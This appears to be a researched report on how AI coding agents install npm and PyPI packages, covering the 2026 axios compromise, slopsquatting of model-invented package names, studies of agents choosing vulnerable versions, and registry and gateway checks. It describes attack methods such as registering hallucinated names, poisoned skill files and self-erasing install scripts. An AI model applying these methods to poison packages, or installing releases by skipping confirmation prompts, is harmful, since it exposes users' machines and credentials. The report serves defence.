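# Scoring software packages before AI agents install them

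## What happens when an AI agent installs a package?

An AI coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, write code and run commands on a computer. Much of the code it relies on comes from packages, which are reusable pieces of software that programmers publish so that others don't have to write the same functions again. A registry is a public service that stores packages and lets anyone download them. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts over 3.57 million packages on npm, the registry for JavaScript. PyPI is the registry for Python.

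Each published version of a package is a release. Almost anyone can publish one, and Guo and colleagues describe npm's gatekeeping as minimal. A new release takes seconds to publish and is then available worldwide, as Datadog Security Labs notes in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). An agent that installs a package therefore runs a stranger's code on its user's machine, often before any person has looked at it. Whether an automated check can catch a dangerous release in time depends on what happens between the install command and the code running.

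### From the command to the running code

Suppose a user asks an agent for a small program that fetches data from a web service. The agent chooses axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and runs `npm install axios`. npm is the package manager, the program on the user's machine that downloads packages from the registry of the same name. The agent may have gotten the name "axios" from the model's training data, a web page or a file in the project. npm can check whether a package with that name exists, but not whether it is the one the user would have wanted.

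Next, npm selects a release. The bare command takes whichever release carries the registry's `latest` tag. A project that already uses axios usually states a range instead. The range `^1.14.0` accepts any 1.x release from 1.14.0 upwards, including those written after the range was set, while a plain `1.14.0` accepts only that release.

Axios needs other packages to work, and those may need others. A package installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency. npm chooses a release for each one in the same way, and most developers never see the resulting list. Earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found that an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others, and Datadog Security Labs put the transitive dependencies of a modern JavaScript application in the hundreds or thousands.

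A lockfile can preserve all these choices by recording the exact releases that a project installs, so that the next install fetches the same ones. But agents often start new projects, which have no lockfile, and add or update packages, which requires writing new entries.

The package manager then downloads the files and unpacks them into the project's folder. Nothing inside the package has run yet, but the package may contain an install script, a command that the package manager can run during installation, before anyone uses the package. Some packages need one to compile part of their code. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, according to a figure that Guo and colleagues quote, but the scripts run with the full privileges of the user who ran the install command. In March 2026 npm ran them automatically, though npm 12 has since changed how it handles them.

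The last step is the import, when the finished program loads the library and runs its code. Harmful code can run at this step without an install script, so blocking install scripts would not stop it. Attackers who compromised the Python package telnyx in the same month put 74 lines into one of the library's own source files (Desimone, 2026, *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*).

A malicious package, such as the poisoned version of telnyx, is one that someone wrote or altered to do harm. A vulnerable package has an unintended flaw that an attacker might later exploit. The usual fix for a vulnerable package is to update quickly, but updating quickly also exposes a project to malicious releases on their first day. Databases of known flaws help little against malicious releases, which do their damage before anyone has listed them.

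### How a bad package gets in

Attackers have four main routes into this process, and they enter it at different steps.

The first is a lookalike name. The attacker registers a name close to that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype or misremember the real one. This is called typosquatting, but name confusion can also arise without typing errors. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 1,232 documented attacks that distinguishes 13 mechanisms of name confusion.

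Language models have given attackers another route. A hallucinated package name is one that a model suggests although no such package exists. An attacker who learns of the suggestion can register the name and publish malware under it. The attack doesn't depend on a typing mistake, because the registry supplies the malware when the agent requests the exact name it generated.

Dependency confusion exploits the way package managers resolve names. An attacker who discovers the name of a company's private package publishes a public package with the same name. If the company's package manager also checks the public registry, it may fetch the attacker's package instead.

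In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of a maintainer's account or credentials and publishes a new release of a trusted package. Checking the spelling of the package name doesn't catch this, because the name is correct and the project is real. Guo and colleagues list ua-parser-js, coa and rc among the earlier npm packages whose compromise affected thousands of projects.

### The axios compromise of 31 March 2026

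Attackers compromised Axios itself by taking over an account. The library has over 100 million weekly downloads (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*), and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it (Datadog Security Labs).

The lead maintainer's post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]* quotes at length, gives the best account of how the attacker got in. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted the maintainer. The impostor had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding, and invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with plausible channels and what were probably fake staff profiles. They then met by video on Microsoft Teams, apparently with several people present. During the meeting, a message said that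 something on the maintainer's system was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, thinking it was part of Teams. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker operate the machine from a distance, and it gave the attacker the npm account's credentials.

Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) records that the maintainer had two-factor authentication switched on. A second factor is a weak defence once the attacker controls the maintainer's computer. Larsen and colleagues, writing for Google, attribute the attack to a North Korean group that Google tracks as UNC1069. Microsoft (2026) also attributes it to a North Korean state actor, which it calls Sapphire Sleet.

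The poisoned releases were almost identical to the good ones. *axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) compared 86 files of axios 1.14.1 with those of 1.14.0 and found that only one differed, `package.json`, which lists a package's dependencies and scripts. The attacker had added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, that no axios code imports. It was a copy of crypto-js, a well-known cryptography library, with an install script added. The attack also used a lookalike name, though no victim had to mistype anything. Presumably the name only had to look harmless to someone skimming a list.

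Anyone who installed the new version of axios also received plain-crypto-js as a transitive dependency, and npm ran that package's script. The script identified the operating system and downloaded a remote access trojan built for it. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's `package.json` with a clean copy that gave the version as 4.2.0 instead of 4.2.1. A developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have found what looked like an ordinary cryptography library. Kurmi measured the malware contacting the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command, before npm had finished.

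Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) and a timeline from Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' machines, describe what happened in the hours around the release. Elastic Security Labs, the threat research group at Desimone's employer, adds one more entry to the timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes a clean plain-crypto-js 4.2.0 | Maintainer's post-mortem, in Solar Designer |
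| 30 March, 23:59 | The attacker publishes 4.2.1, with the malicious install script | Socket |
| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags 4.2.1 as malware | Socket |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 | Maintainer's post-mortem |
| 00:23 | First infection on a machine that Huntress monitors | Huntress |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, for users of the older series | Maintainer's post-mortem |
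| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer moves to deprecate both releases and contacts npm | Maintainer's post-mortem |
| 01:50 | Elastic files a security advisory with the axios project | Elastic Security Labs |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios releases | Maintainer's post-mortem |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js | Maintainer's post-mortem |

The accounts agree closely on when the attack began but less on when it ended. Larsen and colleagues put the end at 03:20, Huntress at about 03:30 and Datadog Security Labs at about 03:40. The maintainer's time of 03:15 is better supported, because Kurmi found the same minute in the registry's own record of the last change to axios. If the attack ended then, release 1.14.1 was available for about 2 hours 53 minutes and 0.30.4 for about 2 hours 15 minutes.

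Several investigators found the attack independently. Socket's scanner caught the dependency sixteen minutes before the first poisoned axios release existed. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check packages before they run, though Socket sells such checks and its alarm did not stop the registry from serving the file. Desimone, an engineer at the security company Elastic, caught axios 0.30.4 with a three-day-old tool that compared each new release of the 15,000 most popular packages with the previous one and asked a language model whether the changes looked malicious. At 01:49 UTC, an analyst at Huntress noticed the same odd program on victims' machines in several unrelated organisations.

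Getting the releases removed took longer than finding them. Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced, and npm's reporting form returned an error. Kurmi opened public reports on the axios project page, but the attacker used the maintainer's stolen account to delete two of them. According to Datadog Security Labs, the second axios maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so could not revoke its access and had to contact npm directly.

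The release spread through ordinary version ranges. Socket gives the example of Gatsby, a tool for building websites, which accepted any axios release from 1.6.4 up to the next major version. A new Gatsby project created in those three hours could therefore fetch the poisoned release, even though Gatsby's own code was sound. Huntress saw at least 135 of the machines it monitors contact the attacker's server, but no source gives a worldwide total. The damage may have been smaller than the attacker intended, because Datadog Security Labs found programming errors in the Linux and Windows versions of the trojan, including one that crashed the trojan inside containers. Huntress, however, describes the Windows version as fully working.

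OpenAI was one of the victims. Its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 while it had access to the certificate that marks OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the certificate had probably not leaked, but replaced it and required all its Mac users to update. It traced the incident to a misconfiguration in the workflow, which followed a movable version tag and set no minimum age for new packages.

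### What an agent changes

None of this needed an AI agent, because build systems have installed packages unattended for years. Huntress thinks automated builds and developers' machines with open version ranges explain the first infection, which came 89 seconds after publication. Agents bring unattended installs to the developer's own computer.

The most obvious difference between agents and people is speed. An agent can add a package, run the program, hit an error and try another package within a minute or two, and each new package requires choosing releases again. People were already quick to adopt new releases. Datadog Security Labs report that half of the organisations they studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. They add that it is hard to track which library versions a coding agent is using, which makes mistakes slower to find.

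An agent with permission to run commands can also install an unfamiliar package without pausing, where a person might first look at its project page or ask a colleague. The usual confirmation prompts are easy to switch off. *Welcome to Transitive Dependency Hell*, by RoseSecurity, reconstructs an infection that began with `npx --yes @datadog/datadog-ci --help`. This command fetches a legitimate tool and runs it at once, and `--yes` skips the confirmation. RoseSecurity remarks that the developer "(or Claude)" may have typed it.

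Hesitation helps against a lookalike or hallucinated name, where a person might notice something odd, but it doesn't catch every harmful package. A careful person asked to approve `npm install axios` on the night of 31 March would have said yes, because the name was correct, the library was famous, and the harmful code was in a dependency the person had not asked for. Measurement is needed to tell whether agents choose worse packages than people do.

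The risk to credentials is more serious. An agent on a developer's machine usually runs with that developer's permissions, so an install script it triggers can read whatever the developer can. In *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells victims to replace secrets such as access tokens for source code, keys to cloud services, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and npm tokens. An attacker with an npm token may also be able to publish packages under the victim's name and use them to repeat the attack. CISA also advises organisations to turn install scripts off.

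There is little direct evidence about agents in the axios case. ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* reports the malware running on machines that also ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, but does not establish whether the agent installed it. Socket found two OpenClaw-related packages on npm that contained the same malware. Their publishers had probably built them during the three hours and included the malware by accident.

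A program could have found warning signs in the axios releases before running any code. The maintainer's email address had changed, the releases had bypassed the project's usual publishing system, and a new dependency, less than an hour old, had an install script. Each of these observable facts is a signal, but no single signal proves that a release is malicious, since honest maintainers also change addresses and add dependencies.

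A package score is a number or verdict that estimates the risk of a package or release from several signals. A program can compute the score before any of the release's code runs, and the agent, or the system that controls the agent, can use it to decide whether to install the release.

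## Do AI agents choose packages less safely than people do?

AI agents probably choose packages somewhat less safely than people do, if safety means avoiding versions with known flaws. It is unclear whether they also install more malware, because the large studies count known flaws and invented package names, not attacks.

An agent can go wrong in three ways when it chooses a package. It can pick a version of a real package that has a known vulnerability. It can request a package name that the model hallucinated. Or it can pick the right package but receive a malicious release of it, as users of axios did in March 2026. A check that stops one of these may not stop the others.

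### Versions with known vulnerabilities

The most direct comparison is *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), which studied pull requests in 2,807 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that its maintainers can accept or refuse. Agents such as Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex wrote 33,596 of the pull requests, and people wrote 6,618.

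A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest file. The team compared these files before and after each pull request and found 117,062 dependency changes. For every package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether a public advisory already listed a vulnerability in the chosen version. They ignored later advisories so that vulnerabilities not yet made public wouldn't count against either agents or people.

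| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of those, a patched version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of those, the fix needs a major upgrade | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable packages removed or updated away | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

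Agents chose a vulnerable version one and a half times as often as people, though both did so rarely. The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo. A major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, may change how a package works, so the code that uses it may need rewriting.

The large gap in net effect exists mostly because people got rid of 1,149 more vulnerable packages than agents did. Agents also introduced 265 more than people did. Agents did hardly any worse on critical vulnerabilities. Their choices introduced 290 and people's introduced 305, which is nearly the same rate per package chosen.

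None of this shows that an agent would choose worse than a person doing the same job. Clearing security warnings removes many vulnerable packages, so if projects mostly give that work to people, people will have the better net effect regardless of how well they choose packages. People and agents do seem to have been doing different kinds of work. A quarter of the human pull requests added at least 534 lines, while a quarter of the agents' added at least 254. The human pull requests also averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents', so a few big clean-ups could account for much of the human total.

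The study also doesn't cleanly separate agents' choices from people's. Someone may have told the agent which version to use, and some of the "human" pull requests may contain code from an AI assistant. Singla and colleagues recognise that the tasks differed. They call the human figures a "contextual baseline" and did not run a statistical test on the main difference. The study appeared in January 2026, so the agents in it are now old.

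A fairer test would give agents and people the same tasks. An earlier version of the study, titled *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, proposed DepDec-Bench, a benchmark for agents' dependency choices, but the current version reports only the pull requests.

It is unclear how often agents add packages. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same collection and found that 1.3%, or about 350, added a new dependency. But Singla and colleagues counted roughly 24,000 added dependencies. New projects whose first manifest lists dozens of packages may explain part of the gap, but the two teams probably also counted different things.

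### Why models pick old versions

A model that writes a version number from memory tends to write an old one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. They told the models either to put a version number in a comment beside each library or to write a requirements file, Python's usual list of packages, where version numbers were optional. The team then looked up each version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities.

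When models specified library versions in comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Better-known models did not stand out, with rates of 46.2% for GPT-5.4, 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models specified versions in requirements files, the range was 21.8% to 44.3%.

The models mostly recommended the same versions. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version comments gave 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. The typical recommended version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. The models probably favored old releases because those appear in more tutorials and project files, but people have also had longer to find flaws in them. Most of the flaws were public before the training data ended, so the models had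 apparently not learned to connect a version number with its known vulnerabilities.

These rates are not comparable with the far lower 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues counted tasks instead of single packages and included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. They had no human group, and the models they tested answered once, with no chance to look anything up.

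The numbers also include versions the models didn't choose, because when a model gave no version, the team counted the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable release was Django 6.0.1, with 400 appearances across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training data of nine of the ten models had ended, so most of those appearances must come from the counting rule. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of libraries in its requirements files, yet 28.1% of its tasks counted as vulnerable. A person who installed the newest releases that month would have done about as badly. When the same model had to supply version numbers, the share rose from 28.1% to 46.2%, and that rise better measures the harm of relying on its memory.

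Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, but this made almost no difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse. Giving the models a list of safe versions worked much better, cutting the share of vulnerable tasks to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The share could not reach zero because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known flaws and the models also used libraries that were not on the list. The list also made most models' code more likely to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on a set of programming tests rose from 7% to 46%, because many of the versions it chose without the list would no longer install.

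Recommending an old version, such as a release from 2023, does protect users from malicious releases that attackers have just published. An agent that installs axios without stating a version gets the latest release, which on the night of 31 March was the malicious 1.14.1. Twist and Zhang found that agents stated a version in 75% of the pull requests that added a dependency, but a stated version can be a range that still allows new releases. Advice to "always use the latest version" would therefore reduce the risks of old versions but increase the risk of installing a malicious new one.

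### Names that do not exist

When a language model hallucinates a package name, it tends to combine pieces of real names into a plausible one. Registering such a name as a trap is called slopsquatting. Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages in them. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open-source models named did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. People still quote these figures, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

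In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026, putting the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model whose weights are public, was no longer an outlier. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

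Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported higher rates of invented package names, from 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct imports as inventions. A Python library can have one name on the registry and another in code. For example, a programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`. In November 2026 Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live registries and removed such cases, and the rates fell by about a fifth.

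The best of the five models, at 3.63%, was no better than the best one from 2024, at 3.59%. This lack of progress is surprising, but the test may not reflect what agents do now. Two of the five were smaller, cheaper models, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning turned down to save money. None of the five could search, and an agent that can search may do much better. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that a coding assistant looking for code repositories, not packages, found the right one in 93.4% of runs when it searched first, but invented one in 99.1% of runs when it didn't search.

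Small models that people run on their own computers are much less reliable. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and one very small Qwen model invented nearly half. Giving the models retrieved information cut the average to 11.5%. The rate also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), local coding models invented names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks but 40 to 73% on prompts written to provoke this.

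People misremember package names too, but none of these studies measured how often. The clearer difference is that models repeat one another's mistakes. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models at once, whereas people's typing errors are scattered over many spellings.

### Invented names in use

In one early case, models kept suggesting the name `huggingface-cli` for a tool whose correct install name is `huggingface_hub[cli]`. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated scanners and mirrors, which routinely download new packages.

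In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that 237 GitHub repositories referred to an npm package, `react-codeshift`, that did not exist. A model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traced the name to a single upload of 47 AI-written "skills", which are text files of instructions for agents. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese, without anyone noticing that the command to run the package could not work.

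Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is usual for a new package, and then one to four times a day. Downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skill files. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on five days of small numbers, and download counts do not show who or what ran the install command.

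Over about six months, Churilov tracked 2,282 package names that models had invented, and 25 of them, about 1%, were registered. Most of the new packages went uninspected, but at least one was a harmless placeholder and one carried malware. A list of the names that all five models invent had leaked by accident. Those names were registered no more often than the rest, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Churilov also found that the models still recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, even after the registries had removed it.

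Attackers may be getting more interested in the package names that AI models invent. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that a single campaign had put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, with plausible names like those AI models invent. The style of the names alone does not prove that any model had recommended them. OpenSourceMalware cites a clearer example of an attacker using an invented name, a package called Events Channel, which had 168,000 downloads and was still on npm after someone had reported it. It is unknown how many of those downloads followed a model's suggestion.

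### Which check catches which failure

The usual advice against invented names is to check that the package exists. This is useful when someone writes a name into a skill file or a set of instructions that others will follow later. At install time the check is redundant, because a package manager cannot install a package that doesn't exist. The check also won't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, because the package then exists.

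Checking that a package exists is also a poor test because the name may belong to a package that does something else. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The package for that is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

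| Failure | Vulnerability database | Existence check | Package score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version with a known flaw | Catches it | Passes it | Adds little |
| Invented name, not registered | Has no entry | Catches it | Has nothing to score |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker | Catches it only after a report | Passes it | May catch it |
| Malicious release of a real package | Catches it only after a report | Passes it | May catch it |

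A lookup in a vulnerability database is the right way to check for known flaws because it gives a definite answer. A patched version existed for most of the bad choices that Singla and colleagues counted. A score based on a package's age or popularity would only estimate what the database already records, and it might even favour the old, popular releases that have collected the most known flaws.

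A package score is more useful when nobody has reported anything yet, because a newly registered name with no history looks different from an established library, even if both exist. Raj and Sahu built a check like this. It first checks whether the package exists on PyPI, then passes the name and the package's registry data to a classifier trained on examples to sort packages into risky and safe. On 300 test prompts, 76% of runs ended with code free of invented names. A score would probably still let `tabula` through, because the package is old and harmless. To catch that mistake, the agent has to read the description and notice that the package does something else.

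A malicious release of a trusted package is the hardest case. In the axios attack, the harmful dependency would have passed an existence check and would not have appeared in a database of published advisories at first. But a score could have reflected its age and install script.

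## Where between publication and execution can a check be placed?

A check can run at five points between a release's publication and its execution: in the registry at upload, in the registry after release, at a gateway, in the package manager, and during pull request review. Review comes too late to protect the agent's machine, because the agent has usually run the new package before it proposes its change. The other checks can act in time, but each one misses some installs.

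| Checkpoint | What it can see | Whom it protects | How long it can take | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, at upload | The files, the publisher's account, earlier releases | Everyone who installs from the registry | Minutes | Code from Git, a web address or a local folder |
| Registry, after release | The same, plus reports from users and researchers | Everyone who has not installed yet | Hours, while installs continue | Copies in mirrors and caches |
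| Gateway | Each request, the registry's data, the organisation's own rules | Machines set up to use it | Days, for a new release | Machines that contact the registry directly |
| Package manager | All the releases it is about to install, and the lockfile | Users of a recent version who leave the check on | Seconds | Older versions, other download tools |
| Pull request | Changes to the manifest and lockfile | Everyone who later uses the merged code | Hours or days | Anything installed while drafting |

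### The registry at upload

A check at upload protects every user, because nobody can install a release that the registry refuses to publish. Guo and colleagues say that npm does no scanning before publication, and they think this is why 80.3% of the malicious packages they studied used no techniques to evade detection.

npm now scans each new release for malware before anyone can install it. GitHub, which owns npm, announced the scan on 28 July in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) without giving a start date. By early September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) described it as already in place. Depending on the result, npm publishes the release, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The delay is usually about five minutes, but can reach 15 minutes or more at busy times.

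Guo and colleagues' statement needed a small qualification even before July. In September 2025 npm blocked uploads that contained known traces of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread by publishing copies of itself in other packages, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). npm also scanned every release, but only after publishing it. In April 2026 GitHub said that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. npm received over 30,000 packages a day, so wrongly blocking even 1% of them would have disrupted hundreds of honest publishers daily.

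OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports scanning before publication but doubts the scanner. It argues that npm has only moved the same tool earlier, and that a five-minute decision is incompatible with the human review GitHub described in April. But five minutes may be the time only for releases that raise no suspicion, since npm can hold the others for human review. Still, npm can now also block releases, and GitHub has not published how often it blocks harmless ones or how much malware it catches.

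GitHub seems to expect false alarms. Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing network defences, contain code that looks like malware. Their maintainers must now declare this in `package.json`, include a file explaining the code's legitimate use, and keep the declaration in every later release. OpenSourceMalware points out that attackers will not make this declaration.

OpenSourceMalware also thinks five minutes is too short to run a package in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a scanner can watch what the code does. But in Guo and colleagues' tests on packages of about 3,000 lines, a tool that runs the code took 18 seconds on average, and the slowest tool, which queries a language model several times, took 146 seconds. At 30,000 packages a day, npm would need to run about 51 copies of the slowest tool in parallel, which a company of GitHub's size can afford. A short test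 would still miss malware that waits a week before acting, or a harmless first release whose author plans to add malware later.

Malicious releases have continued to appear on npm since the announcement. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package in late August. In November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) reported a malicious npm release that attackers had published through a hijacked maintainer account. These cases show that the scan doesn't stop every malicious release, but they can't show how effective it is because nobody outside GitHub knows how many it has stopped.

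Counting blocked packages also would not measure how well a check protects users. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes research by the data company Databricks on about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but over 99% of the recorded download exposure. A scanner that missed the hijacked packages could therefore catch nine out of ten malicious packages and still leave nearly all of the exposure in place.

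### Staged publishing

npm offers maintainers another safeguard at upload, which tests who is publishing and not what the files contain. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) made it generally available in May. Many projects publish through an automated workflow, and anyone who takes over the workflow can normally publish too. With staged publishing, the workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer then has to approve it on npm's website or from the command line, using a second factor. Since September the approval button has stayed disabled until the malware scan finishes.

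Staged publishing has no fixed waiting time, unlike an upload queue, where the registry holds every release for a set period. It is also optional, and a project gets the full benefit only if it stops its workflow from publishing directly, as GitHub recommends.

Staged publishing is a good defence against stolen workflow credentials, but it would have been weaker in the axios attack, because the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer and might have been able to approve the release from there. A rule that npm introduced in June 2026 could have helped more. According to GitHub, it makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. The email address on the axios account changed before the attack ended. If the attacker changed it before publishing, the rule would have stopped the release, although an attacker who knew about the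 rule could leave the address unchanged.

### What PyPI checks

As of early December 2026, PyPI had not announced a comparable hold for malware scanning. The upload checks it has described in recent months cover other problems, such as badly formed files, overlong version numbers and disposable email addresses.

PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). A Python release can consist of several files, for example for different operating systems, and a maintainer can add files after the first upload. Before the rule, an attacker with stolen credentials could therefore have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. PyPI does not have staged publishing yet because the Python community has not finished the standard for it.

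### The registry after release

PyPI mainly relies on finding malware after publication. Outside researchers scan new packages and report what they find, and users can report a project with a button on its page. Administrators can then quarantine the project, which PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes as marking it as potentially harmful and preventing easy installation. Because administrators can lift a quarantine if the report was wrong, they can act on weaker evidence than they would need to delete the project.

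A check after release can use more evidence than a scan at upload, including what the malware did to its first victims. But installs continue while people collect that evidence. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timing for two popular packages that attackers hijacked in March, telnyx and LiteLLM (a library for calling different language models).

| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
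| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, or nearly 800 times a minute. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were set to fetch the newest release. The other installs were unaffected because they were set to fetch an older one.

The telnyx quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and quarantines a package without an administrator once its reports carry enough weight. The quarantine was still slower than the LiteLLM response, presumably because the system had to wait for enough reports. Automatic quarantine saves administrators' time but can't happen until somebody notices the attack.

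According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who works with a few volunteers and outside reporters. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. That is quick for such a small team, but an agent can install a package in seconds.

npm also removes malicious packages after release, as it did with axios after nearly three hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that people usually catch hijacked releases of popular packages within hours. OpenSourceMalware complains that npm still serves thousands of less prominent packages that credible researchers have reported.

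Many organisations and public services keep mirrors, which are copies of the registry's files, and these may still serve a release after the registry has deleted it. Guo and colleagues used such mirrors to recover 4,547 malicious versions that npm no longer offered. A build system that installs from an outdated mirror can get the same files.

### A gateway

A gateway is a proxy that passes requests on to the registry and returns the responses. For each package, npm normally requests metadata from the public registry, including the list of releases, and then downloads the file it has selected. An administrator can change one setting so that npm sends both requests to the gateway, which can then block the download. The agent still runs the same command, such as `npm install axios`.

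The best-documented recent example is GitHub's package firewall. GitHub (2026) released it in October as a public preview for organisations on its Enterprise Cloud plan, and it currently covers only npm. It sits between the registry and machines such as build servers or those running coding agents. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) lists five rules that an administrator can set. The last column below gives an estimate of what each rule would have done on the night of the axios attack.

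| Rule | What it blocks | Axios attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malware advisory | Releases that GitHub's advisory database lists as malware | Passes until someone lists it |
| Known vulnerability | Releases with listed flaws, by default only critical ones | Passes |
| Attestation downgrade | A release without a provenance attestation when earlier ones had it | Probably blocks axios 1.14.1 |
| New install script | A package that has recently added an install script | Probably blocks plain-crypto-js 4.2.1 |
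| Minimum age | Releases younger than a set age, by default one day | Blocks both |

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a release. The minimum age rule, or cooldown, blocks installation of a release until it has been public for a set time. The firewall applies these rules separately instead of combining them into a package score, but a gateway could check a score at the same point.

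The malware rule is a blocklist, a list of releases that the gateway refuses. A blocklist rarely raises false alarms if people check the entries, but it lags behind attacks and may be far from complete. GitHub says its database gains about 18 malicious npm packages a day, but in an April post it said that hundreds were published daily. Part of the gap may come from advisories that cover several releases, or from spam that npm deletes without listing.

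An approval list instead names the packages that the gateway lets through. In its strictest form, the gateway blocks everything else, so someone has to decide on every new package. That suits a bank better than a team whose agents try ten libraries in an afternoon. GitHub's firewall relies on approval less. It allows any package that doesn't break a rule, and users who think a block is mistaken can ask an administrator for an exception.

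In the firewall that Endor Labs sells, a package that matches an exception skips all other checks, including the one for malware. If an organisation excepted all of axios rather than a single release, the firewall would allow the poisoned release.

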